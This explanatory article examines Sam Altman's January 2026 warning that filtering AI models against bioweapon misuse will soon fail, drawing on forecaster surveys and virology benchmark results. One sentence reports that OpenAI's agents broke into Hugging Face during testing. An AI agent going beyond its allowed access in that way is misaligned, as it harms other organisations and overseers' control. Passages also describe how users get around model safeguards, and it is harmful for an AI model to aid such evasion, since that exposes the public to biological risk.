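# Sam Altman's January 2026 warning about AI and biological attacks

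## What Altman said at the town hall

In January 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a room of software developers that if something went visibly wrong with artificial intelligence that year, biology was a reasonable guess for where it would happen. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tries to stop people from using its products to build biological weapons, as do its competitors. Altman said that this kind of prevention would not work for much longer, and that the world should get better at withstanding attacks and outbreaks instead of counting on AI companies to prevent them all.

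Altman's remarks concern biosecurity, the field that deals with the deliberate misuse of biology and with limiting the harm from it. Few people have the knowledge and laboratory skill to make a dangerous virus, bacterium or other pathogen. AI models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data, can now explain a lot of biology to anyone who asks. The fear is that they will let more people attempt an attack, or help trained people attempt a worse one.

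Altman was speaking at what he called a "town hall for AI builders". He announced it on X on 25 January, in a post that ASCII.jp (2026) reprinted, and said it would be livestreamed on YouTube the next day at 4 pm Pacific time. The financial news outlet Benzinga also gave the date as Monday, 26 January. Some accounts put the event on 27 January because 4 pm in California is midnight in London and 9 am the next day in Tokyo.

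In *OpenAI Townhall*, Nguyen, one of the guests, says the event took place at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco's Mission Bay district. The audience included builders from many companies and students from ChatGPT Lab, a group whose members compare notes on how their campuses use AI. The recording, listed on OpenAI's community forum as *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*, runs for about an hour. Most of it concerns software, including whether programmers will keep their jobs, how fast prices will fall, and what a startup can build that OpenAI will not copy. Only one of about twenty answers dealt with biosecurity.

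The question came from an audience member. Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), a written summary of the session, describes the questioner as a Stanford biosecurity researcher. Wallstreetcn's *"We really messed up"! Ultraman rarely live-streams "reflection"* (2026) gives a fuller version of the exchange, in which the questioner introduces themselves as a Stanford student who runs a biosecurity startup. The two descriptions are compatible, and the self-description is the better evidence. The student asked where safety fitted into a future of AI-run science, given the dangers of AI-assisted work on organisms. Altman asked whether that meant safety in general or biology in particular, and the student said both, but preferably biology.

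### The answer

Altman's reply contains four claims that evidence can support or undermine:

- Current AI models are already "quite good at bio".
- Restricting access to models and filtering their use "isn't going to work for much longer".
- AI security needs "to move from one of blocking to one of resilience", and AI can help with the defence.
- If something goes "visibly really wrong for AI this year", then "bio would be a reasonable bet".

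The wording of the resilience claim comes from *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026), an article on the trade site SecurityBrief UK. The other quotations come from Stellar Moments.

In Wallstreetcn's translation, Altman began by saying that AI could go wrong in many ways in 2026 and that biology was one that worried OpenAI a great deal. He said the current strategy, both at OpenAI and around the world, was to limit who can use the models and to add classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. He did not expect that strategy to last. He then borrowed a comparison to fire from Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. Fire brought great benefits but also burned down cities, and people first tried to restrict it, then learned to live with it through fire codes and flame-resistant materials.

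Altman went on to say that AI creates real problems in bioterrorism and cybersecurity but is also part of the solution. He said OpenAI had been talking with biologists and companies about how to respond to a new pathogen, and that many of them had found AI helpful, though he warned that technology alone would not be enough. He was very anxious about the situation and saw no path other than resilience. He then made his bet on biology and added that plenty of other things could go wrong in the following years.

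### How others retold it

The published accounts differ mostly in how urgent and how certain they make Altman sound.

Tarre's article quotes Altman most fully on resilience, including his call for a "society-wide effort" to build the necessary infrastructure instead of relying on "labs that we trust to sort of always block" misuse. But Tarre omits the bet on biology and paraphrases the claim about blocking as a statement that such efforts "will not scale indefinitely". Anyone who read only that article would conclude that Altman expected filters to fall short someday. Stellar Moments quotes him as saying they would not work "much longer", and Wallstreetcn's translators understood him the same way. He almost certainly said that filters would fall short soon.

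Tarre's quotation shows more clearly than the other retellings that Altman was recommending the shift "for AI security generally", with biology as the most pressing case. He had a wider range of threats in mind than the headlines about bioweapons suggest.

Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service, presents the session twice on the same page, once as a news article and once as a full interview. The text went from English into Chinese and back, so the page is useful for following the order of Altman's argument but not for quoting him. Altman appears as "Ultraman", because a common Chinese spelling of his name is also that of the Japanese superhero. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 becomes "GPT-5.2x". Where Stellar Moments quotes Altman as saying that the models' scientific progress was "no longer super trivial", the news article describes progress that is no longer "at a level that can be considered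 optional". The page uses "biosafety" throughout where an English speaker would say "biosecurity", because one Chinese term covers both. In English, biosafety usually means preventing laboratory accidents.

It also contains the clearest case of exaggeration. The interview stays close to Altman's English, in which biology is "a reasonable area to speculate" if something major and obvious goes wrong with AI this year. The news article above it calls biology the "most likely" area for such an accident, but a reasonable guess need not be the most likely one, let alone more likely than all the others combined. The article's heading also calls biosafety the biggest concern for 2026, whereas Altman had called it one concern among several.

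Stellar Moments quotes the sentence accurately, but its closing commentary drops the "if" and shortens it to a bet on "what goes wrong this year". Altman was saying where a disaster would probably fall if there was one, and the shortened version makes him seem to forecast a disaster. To use invented figures, suppose someone thought there was a 10 percent chance of a visibly serious AI failure in 2026, and a 40 percent chance that such a failure, if it came, would be biological. Biology would be a reasonable bet for that person, but the chance of a visible biological disaster involving AI would be only 4 percent (0.10 × 0.40). Altman gave no figure for either probability. He also didn't name a pathogen, a kind of attacker or a number of casualties, or say what would count as "visibly" wrong, a word that seems to exclude a plot that the police stopped early or one that failed without anybody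 noticing.

### What "good at biology" means

Chatbots and specialised biological design tools can both be good at biology, but Altman's answer was mainly about general models of the kind OpenAI sells. A chatbot such as ChatGPT learned mainly from text, and a user can ask it to explain a paper, plan an experiment or work out why one failed. A biological design tool learned from biological data, like protein structures or genomes, and typically produces a design or prediction, such as a new protein or the likely effect of a mutation. Someone with no training can use a chatbot at once, but using a design tool well generally takes more expertise, both to pose the problem and to act on the result. The distinction is not sharp, since a chatbot can help a user operate a design tool, and developers now also build language models for biologists. OpenAI introduced one, GPT-Rosalind, in April 2026,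 according to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026).

Most biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Understanding how a virus infects a cell, for example, helps with making a vaccine and could help with making a weapon. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) quotes a post in which OpenAI made this point about its own models seven months before the town hall. OpenAI listed reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments, all of which would be useful to any pharmaceutical company. A developer therefore cannot simply remove the dangerous part of a model's biological knowledge and keep the rest, although it can try to withhold the most sensitive pieces.

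What matters for the risk is uplift: how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the same person using other sources. As a formula,

uplift = P(success with the model and other sources) − P(success with other sources alone)

where P stands for probability. The subtraction is what separates uplift from a test score. A model might answer every question in a virology exam and provide no uplift at all, if the person could have found the same answers in a textbook and was always going to fail at the laboratory bench. The same result can also sound large or small depending on how someone reports it. If a model raises the chance of success from 2 percent to 6 percent, it has added four percentage points, and it has also tripled the chance.

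Uplift depends on who is getting the help. Novices, meaning people without laboratory training in the relevant biology, lack facts, which a chatbot can supply. They also lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. Experts already have both and would want something else from a model, such as speed or a solution to an unsolved problem. Because novices far outnumber experts, even a small uplift for them could add many potential attackers. Uplift for experts would involve fewer people, but they might do more harm.

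In the post that Jackson quotes, OpenAI wrote that a model might help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats, or help highly skilled people make bioweapons. Novices seem to have been the more immediate worry, though. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) explains the company's phrase "novice uplift" as letting people without a background in biology do potentially dangerous things. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that AI was not yet helping to create completely unknown biological threats. He was more concerned about people "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with".

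Altman's answer does not quite fit Heidecke's remark. In both Stellar Moments' summary and Wallstreetcn's translation, he describes classifiers meant to stop people from designing or creating pathogens, and the translation specifies new pathogens. That is closer to an expert's project than a novice's. He may have been speaking loosely, or OpenAI's emphasis may have shifted since June 2025. The phrase "quite good at bio" does not settle whether he was worried about experts or novices, and evidence about one group is of little use in assessing the other.

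### What "blocking" covers, and how it can fail

Altman used "blocking" for everything a developer does to prevent misuse at the model itself. According to Jackson, OpenAI's measures include training its models to refuse dangerous requests or answer them safely, and running systems that detect and block suspicious biological activity. Training changes the model's behaviour, while a classifier works from outside and can stop an answer even when the model does not refuse. Blocking also includes restricting access, as in trusted access, where a developer gives fuller capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

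This kind of blocking can fail in two ways. A user may get past the safeguards of a protected model, and the developer can respond by improving its filters. Or the user may turn to a model without meaningful safeguards, in which case improving OpenAI's filters doesn't help. Open-weight models make this second failure possible because anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware, where no company reads the requests or can close the user's account.

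Altman seems to have been thinking chiefly of unprotected models. In Wallstreetcn's translation, he argues against relying on laboratories to block everything because there will be many excellent models in the world. Tarre also connects the limits of filtering to the spread of powerful models. If that is Altman's argument, he could be right even if OpenAI's filters are excellent, because his claim would depend on how capable the freely available models become, and how soon.

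Altman's statement was still striking, because OpenAI had written in its June 2025 post, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, that its approach was "focused on prevention" and that it would not be acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. In the same post, OpenAI also called for governments and outside experts to strengthen defences beyond any single company, so Altman was changing the emphasis rather than reversing the company's position.

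In the week of the town hall, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a plan to block misuse of biological AI tools by managing access to them. *Weekly Recap (January 30, 2026)* (Stephen, 2026) summarises the plan, which would sort tools by how much they could help with misuse, set criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and verify those users. The plan would make little sense if blocking no longer worked, but it is compatible with Altman's view that blocking will not work for much longer.

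### What "resilience" asks for

Resilience is society's capacity to detect, withstand and recover from an attack or outbreak, for example by noticing an unusual infection early and producing vaccines quickly. It can help whether or not any model was blocked and regardless of where the attacker got help, and it also works against natural epidemics. But much of it starts to work only after someone has released a pathogen and the first victims are ill.

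Nothing in the published accounts of Altman's answer suggests that he wanted OpenAI to switch off its safeguards, although a move "from" blocking "to" resilience would literally mean giving up blocking. His point about trusting laboratories reads more naturally as a warning against relying on them alone. His call for resilience is a recommendation, so facts cannot prove it true, but they can show whether better defences are feasible and whether anyone could build them before blocking fails. If, for example, resilience takes ten years to build and blocking lasts for two, the advice may be sound and still leave eight dangerous years.

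Admitting that its safeguards will not last long does OpenAI no good, which is a reason to take Altman's admission seriously. Shifting the main burden of defence from AI developers to society as a whole suits the company better, especially if AI companies then sell some of the tools.

### What evidence would bear on each claim

Tests of AI models most directly measure how good the models are at biology. They cannot measure uplift, which is how much a model helps a person do something, because nobody in the tests is trying to use the answers. To measure uplift, researchers have to give people a task, let some use a model and limit the others to ordinary sources, and compare the results.

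Assessing the claim about blocking requires tests in which skilled people try to get past a developer's filters, and measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind protected ones. Strong test results for the filters would not refute Altman if open-weight models were catching up. The relevant evidence on resilience is the state of disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and sellers' checks on synthetic DNA orders, along with signs that AI is improving any of these.

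Expert judgement is relevant to all four claims, and matters most where nobody can measure anything yet, such as how long blocking will last. The claim about biology is the hardest to check. The obvious evidence is real and attempted attacks, in 2026 and before, but because the claim is conditional, a year in which AI caused no visible disaster would leave it undecided. A serious AI failure in another field would count against it.

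## What AI leaders and outside experts have judged

Altman presented no data at the town hall, only his own testimony. Testimony deserves weight when the speaker is in a position to know and would probably have said something else if the facts were different. Altman sees OpenAI's models before the public does, and his staff see how people try to get around the company's filters. He has no comparable view of what terrorist groups are planning or how quickly a hospital would notice an unusual infection. His word should therefore count for more on how good the models are and how long blocking will keep working than on where AI is most likely to go wrong.

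### OpenAI's warnings from June 2025 to October 2026

On 18 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach its "High" capability threshold in biology. A capability threshold is a level of measured or suspected ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. According to the definition Jackson quotes, a High model could give "meaningful assistance" to novices with basic training in making a biological or chemical threat. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, overstated this slightly by writing of people with no scientific background.

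OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, o3, was still below the threshold, according to BGR, but Heidecke told Axios that he expected some of its successors to reach it. OpenAI promised to hold back any High model until it was confident that it had reduced the risks enough. Heidecke said, in remarks that Nolan reprints, that neither 99 percent nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be enough, because the company needed "near perfection". Seven months later, Altman said that filters would not work for much longer. Both men can be right, since Altman seems to have had other developers' models in mind, but in that case near perfection at OpenAI would not protect against those models.

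In an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Altman warned that someone could misuse AI to engineer a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, according to Storyboard18's *AI misuse could trigger COVID-style pandemic, warns OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. The Singju Post's transcript, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Interview on Tucker Carlson Show* (2025), is dated 10 September 2025. Heidecke had worried more about people copying known threats. Altman probably meant what he said about new pathogens at the town hall, since he had been making that more ambitious claim for four months.

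In April 2026 he explained why he had lost faith in blocking. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), the transcript of a panel discussion, he says the field once assumed there would be very few AIs, so safety meant making sure those few were safe. He now expected many, and said that capable open-source models were coming soon even if every large company restrained its own. He applied this argument first to cybersecurity and then to biology: "Someone at some point is gonna use some model to develop a pathogen." He said the world would therefore need detection systems and rapid treatments, but that OpenAI still had to make its own systems safe.

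That is stronger than his January statement. At the town hall, he guessed where a disaster would come from if there was one. In April, he said unconditionally that somebody would do it. He gave no date, so a period without an attack, however long, would not prove him wrong.

On the same panel, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, said that many of the weaknesses that worry people about AI exist anyway, and that AI makes fixing them more urgent. Altman's remarks don't include this point. Achiam also thought that people paid too little attention to biological threats to the food supply.

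OpenAI was still treating biology as urgent in June, when it published an action plan for "AI-powered biological resilience". By September Altman was mostly talking about other things. *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI developers were "sailing in unknown waters" and that progress on safety would now set the pace of releases, but does not mention biology. The interview followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. On 14 September, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reported a post in which Altman named the two ways AI could go very badly. Humans could lose control of it, or it could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country.

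OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, apparently still counted bioweapons among the worst risks from AI. He published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, in the week that the company released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI Scientist Warns of Bioweapons and Grid Attacks* (Ehsan, 2026) draws on a television segment in which the CNBC reporter Kate Rooney summarised the essay. Her list of worst cases begins with bioweapons, followed by cyber weapons, large-scale hacks and attacks on the electricity grid. The wording is Rooney's, so she may also have been the one who chose to put bioweapons first.

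In October Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", as quoted in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026). The headlines made this sound more reckless than it was. *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) notes that he rejected catastrophic risks and loss of control, and *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) lists misuse, scams and hacks as the kind of harm he meant. A small biological attack, such as a poisoning, might count as one of the "bad things", but one that caused a pandemic plainly would not.

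Altman's October remark fits what he said in January, when he recommended resilience in place of blocking and so conceded that some attacks would get through. In October he said this openly and added that the benefits were worth it.

Altman gave biology as his leading example in January, put it second to cybersecurity in April, and left it off his list of the two worst dangers in September. He was answering different questions, though, so the change is not a retraction. In January he was guessing what might go visibly wrong within a year, and in September he was naming outcomes that could ruin the human future. A terrible epidemic could happen within a year without doing that. Still, anyone who cites Altman as believing that biology is the main danger of AI is relying on what he said in January.

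### Other AI leaders

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in the same month as the town hall. In it he warns of several catastrophes, including bioterrorism, AI systems that escape control, authoritarian takeovers and economic collapse. According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Amodei thought that the "powerful AI" behind these risks was one or two years away, and his remedies included better guardrails on AI models. Altman shared his fear of bioterrorism but predicted that such guardrails would fail.

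Other AI leaders seem to share Altman's fear. In a July 2026 *Behind the Curtain* column, Axios reporters write that they privately ask almost every AI leader they meet which risk worries them most, and almost all name a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. The column also mentions an open letter on AI-derived bioweapons that Altman, Amodei and the heads of AI at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta signed in June 2026.

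This is weaker support for Altman than it looks. Axios gives no names or numbers, so Altman could be one of the leaders it cites. These leaders also talk to each other, compete with each other and read the same research, so their judgments aren't independent. Most importantly, the question was about the worst risk, not the most likely one. Axios says a killer pathogen "isn't a likely scenario", and someone could fear a pathogen most and still expect the next AI disaster to be a cyberattack.

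### What forecasters estimated

Asking many people one precise question avoids some of these problems. The best-known survey on this subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. More than half of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh reposted.

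The institute asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in the year 2028. The median expert, with half the answers above and half below, said 0.3 percent. The institute then asked for the figure again on the assumption that AI had reached various abilities by early 2026. If AI could match the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, an exam in troubleshooting virology experiments, the median rose to 1.5 percent. The superforecasters gave similar answers. These sound like tiny numbers, but they are annual ones. If the risk stayed the same every year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be

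1 − (1 − 0.003)^10 ≈ 3 percent

at the lower figure, and about 14 percent at the higher one.

Most respondents expected AI to reach that test score after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, then found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

The true risk is not necessarily 1.5 percent a year now. Experts asked to imagine an AI that beats virologists at troubleshooting probably pictured one that was also much better at related tasks, including guiding a beginner through hands-on lab work. AI reached that score years early and without those other improvements, so the score may mean less than the experts had assumed.

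A follow-up survey supports the same conclusion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists almost the same question, about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. o3's score was already public, yet the median answer was again 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the respondents were different people from those in the first survey and included a larger share of superforecasters. Still, if people who follow the subject thought the o3 result had multiplied the risk by five, their estimates should have risen at least somewhat.

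It is fair to say that experts take the risk seriously, but their estimates varied widely around the median. A quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005 percent (one in 20,000) or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Parry and colleagues also tested their respondents' judgement by asking them to predict the result of an experiment in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The median respondent expected 27 percent of the AI group to complete all three core tasks, but 5 percent did. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median prediction of 40 percent, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16 percent, although these groups were small.

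Forecasters in the two surveys underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a test and overestimated how much it would help a person in a laboratory.

Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent, and the answers moved closer together. The researchers also asked what people would estimate if a later experiment found that 25 percent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. That fivefold uplift raised the median only to 0.7 percent, a little more than double. One reason may be that the question counts accidents, such as laboratory leaks, as well as attacks. Another is that a beginner who can complete three tasks still needs a motive, equipment and several further skills.

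The 2025 survey also estimated how much blocking would reduce the risk. The institute asked experts to suppose that AI had made half of all non-experts able to produce live influenza virus. Their median risk estimate rose to 1.25 percent, then fell to 0.4 percent once they also assumed a set of safeguards. These included keeping the most capable models proprietary so that nobody can download them, protecting models against users who talk them out of their restrictions, and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen for misuse. The lower estimate assumes that the safeguards hold, whereas Altman expects the rule against downloading to fail or never to exist, so the result does not contradict his view that blocking will fail.

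None of these figures tests his conditional bet on biology. The closest is *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The median expert thought there was a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If such an event happened, the median expert thought there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by a lower tier of causes that included humans deliberately weaponising AI.

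That counts against Altman, because biological attacks are only a part of deliberate weaponisation, and the whole category came out behind hacking and malfunction. In his defence, a threshold of 50 deaths includes many accidents that are nothing like the disaster he seems to have had in mind, and he called biology a reasonable bet without saying that it was the best one. Even so, more forecasters favoured cybersecurity than biology for 2026. Biology also ranked low in a 2022 tournament, held before ChatGPT existed. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 169 forecasters compared AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and that both the experts and the superforecasters thought biology the least likely of the three to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

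Axios cites a higher estimate from a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 researchers put a 12 percent chance on AI's dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. That figure covers much more than biology, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.3 percent a year. The researchers counted anything that killed more than a million people or did $100 billion of damage, which would include a severe enough cyberattack.

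### Whether to discount the warnings

Altman runs a company that sells the technology he is warning about, so his warning could also serve as advertising. A model that can help build a weapon sounds powerful enough to be worth paying for. OpenAI has made a version of this accusation against a competitor. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a staff memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic had built its story on "fear, restriction" and the belief that only a small elite should control AI. Readers can fairly ask whether the same criticism applies to OpenAI.

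The critics' better argument is about conduct. Ehsan points out that Pachocki's essay called for voluntary slowdowns in the same week that his employer released a new flagship model, and that no laboratory had slowed down. Platformer lists OpenAI's efforts against regulation: it lobbied against a Californian safety bill and for a weaker AI Act in the European Union, and it backed a bill in Illinois that would shield it from liability for serious harms. Under that bill OpenAI would have to publish safety reports, and would lose the protection only if it had acted recklessly or on purpose. (Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the lobbying is a matter of record.)

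In the same month that Altman told an audience someone would eventually use a model to develop a pathogen, his company was supporting the Illinois bill, which would limit what it owed if its own model caused the harm. If the bill passed, society would have to build the defences and also bear more of the cost when they failed. That is a good reason to ask who pays for the resilience Altman calls for, though it does not make his call wrong.

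Writing in Transformer, Shakeel Hashim makes a similar complaint about Amodei, who expects powerful AI within a year or two yet proposes to start with transparency laws and add binding rules later. Hashim notes that California's first AI transparency law came almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. He argues that such mild remedies make it easy to dismiss the warning as hype from a chief executive who wants to shape regulation. He wants Anthropic to act as if it believed in the dangers, and he does not claim that they are invented.

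Supporters of the company leaders can reply that someone can release models and still fear them. Altman told the OpenAI panel that the company gets a time advantage as long as it stays at the frontier. On this view, if developers with safeguards have the most capable models, defenders have some time to prepare before anyone can download an equally good one. The argument is coherent, but it is also very convenient for the company because it makes staying ahead of competitors a safety measure. It depends on the lead being long enough to prepare and on somebody using that time.

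They can also point to a 2015 blog post, quoted by Platformer, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that year and had no chatbot to sell. Platformer's columnist is scathing about the lobbying but thinks the chief executives were honest about new risks, citing Anthropic's Mythos model, which proved able to find unknown flaws in decades-old software. That is some evidence of their foresight on cybersecurity, but there is no equivalent yet for biology.

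Altman's motives matter only to the extent that they make him likely to say something whether or not it is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that blocking will fail soon. If Altman would be twice as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false, the listener should raise that estimate to 33 percent after hearing him. If he would be almost as likely to say it either way, for publicity or to build support for a liability shield, the estimate should rise only slightly, to perhaps 21 or 22 percent.

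This test gives different results for his four January claims. OpenAI wants to sell its models to drug companies, so it would say they are good at biology in almost any circumstances, and the statement is not very informative on its own. The prediction about blocking is more informative, because a company that only wanted publicity could have got it by talking about the danger and praising its filters. The test does not apply to the call for resilience, which is advice. Altman has no inside knowledge of would-be attackers that would make his bet on biology more reliable than the forecasters' views, and most of them would have bet on something else.

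Altman could be completely sincere and still be wrong. The virologists whom Parry and colleagues surveyed had no product to promote and knew the laboratory work better than anyone else in the study, but their guesses about what AI would do for beginners were the least accurate of the three groups.

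## What tests of AI models show

Researchers can check Altman's claim that AI models are good at biology by asking the models questions and marking their answers. In most of these tests, specialists write the questions and agree on the answers, then put the same questions to models and human experts. The experts' scores matter as much as the models' because a score of 50 percent could be poor on an easy test but excellent on a hard one.

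The first widely used tests were multiple-choice quizzes about laboratory protocols and hazardous knowledge. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, leading models were getting near-perfect scores on them as early as 2023. Testers call such a test saturated, meaning that scores are too high to show whether one model is better than another. The quizzes also mostly covered facts that anyone could find in a textbook, so even a perfect score was weak evidence of uplift.

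### The Virology Capabilities Test

In spring 2025 SecureBio published a harder exam, the Virology Capabilities Test. It tests the ability to work out what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, which virologists mostly learn at the bench. Virologists with doctorates, or close to finishing them, wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, often with an image, and ends with four to ten statements. An answer earns credit only if it identifies every true statement and no false ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it covers knowledge relevant to misuse but does not measure whether a model could help someone through every step of misuse.

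Guessing rarely works under this marking scheme, because four statements allow 16 possible combinations of answers (2^4) and ten allow 1,024. The scheme can also give low scores to people who judge most statements correctly. If someone judges each statement correctly 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent, they get a six-statement question entirely right only 26 percent of the time (0.8^6). At 90 percent per statement, that rises to 53 percent.

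SecureBio gave 36 virologists questions from their own specialities and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document in which OpenAI reports the model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. In the six-statement example, those scores correspond to judging 78 percent and 87 percent of statements correctly, so the gap between the average virologist and o3 was smaller than it looks. o3 still outperformed 94 percent of the experts, according to Transformer.

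Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that he and his team, who had designed the test, were shocked by the result at first because the questions seemed to need hands-on experience. He came to think that people call such knowledge "tacit" partly because they cannot hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of practice to connect them, whereas a model can. If he is right, some of what looks like laboratory skill is a large amount of poorly organised information that a chatbot can supply to a novice, though the novice would still need the physical skills.

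On this evidence, Altman's first claim was correct when he made it. Nine months before the town hall, OpenAI had a model that outscored almost all the virologists on a test designed to be difficult for them.

### How newer models score

Later models have done better. Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released between June and September 2026, scored 59, 55 and 58 percent on Anthropic's current version of the test. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8 percent when SecureBio tested it, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. These differences are too small to rank the models. Opus 5 scored three points higher than Mythos 5 on the older version of Anthropic's test software but four points lower on the new version.

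The models may be approaching the highest score anyone could get, especially if some questions are ambiguous or have disputed answers, or their progress may only have paused. Four results from about three months are too few to tell which. SecureBio's other exams suggest that GPT-6 Astra has no more knowledge of pathogens than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 65.9 percent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, against 66.5 percent for Sol, and 61.6 percent on a test called WCB, against 67.6 percent for Sol.

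Percentages from different reports are not always comparable. OpenAI uses 322 virology questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a benchmark of 279 and leaves out the 172 that need images. Reports also differ in how they score refusals, since a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. SecureBio excludes refused questions from the calculation. OpenAI publishes the raw score and a second score that counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper limit.

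OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra could help novices. It compared each score with a warning threshold it had set based on human experts' performance.

| Test | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct | Warning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology questions | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in commonly published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
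| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra scored above three of the four lines, but one of those passes depends on how refusals are counted. The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions, so Astra's percentages work out to 38 correct answers and about 16 refusals. Excluding the refusals, as SecureBio would, gives a score of about 86 percent, which is still above the line. Astra clearly failed only the test on mistakes in commonly published protocols, where a good scientist with a doctorate still does better. That weakness is surprising in a model that outperforms virologists, and it is a reason not to treat any single exam as a measure of general biological skill.

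OpenAI based the warning lines on small groups, testing 19 scientists on the published protocols and 12 on the unpublished ones, so a few unusually good or bad participants could have moved either line by several points. The company also suspects that two of the tests Astra passed are saturated, so it is considering retiring them. The textbook quizzes also became saturated, and testers now have to keep writing harder exams to detect improvement.

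### What the thresholds mean

Developers run these tests mainly to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set two thresholds in biology, and OpenAI's roughly match Anthropic's.

The lower threshold, which OpenAI calls High and Anthropic calls CB-1, concerns known weapons and people with limited expertise. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and then use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. The upper threshold concerns new weapons and capable teams. A model would reach OpenAI's Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. It would reach Anthropic's CB-2 if it could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists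 a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

All four definitions describe what people could achieve with a model, which an exam cannot measure. The companies therefore have to use their judgement, and at the lower threshold they have erred on the side of caution. OpenAI says that Astra should "precautionarily" count as High and that laboratory studies with people might change that classification. Anthropic says that it has "conservatively" treated its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, and that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes.

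A company that classifies a model as a precaution cannot rule the danger out and has applied the safeguards it promised for that level. It is not claiming that the model can enable a novice to build a working weapon, or that anyone has used it to do so. News reports often miss this distinction. The label also stops being informative once a developer has applied it, because later models can improve a great deal without changing category. OpenAI gave the same classification to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and to GPT-6 Astra fourteen months later.

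### From ChatGPT Agent to Claude Mythos 5.2

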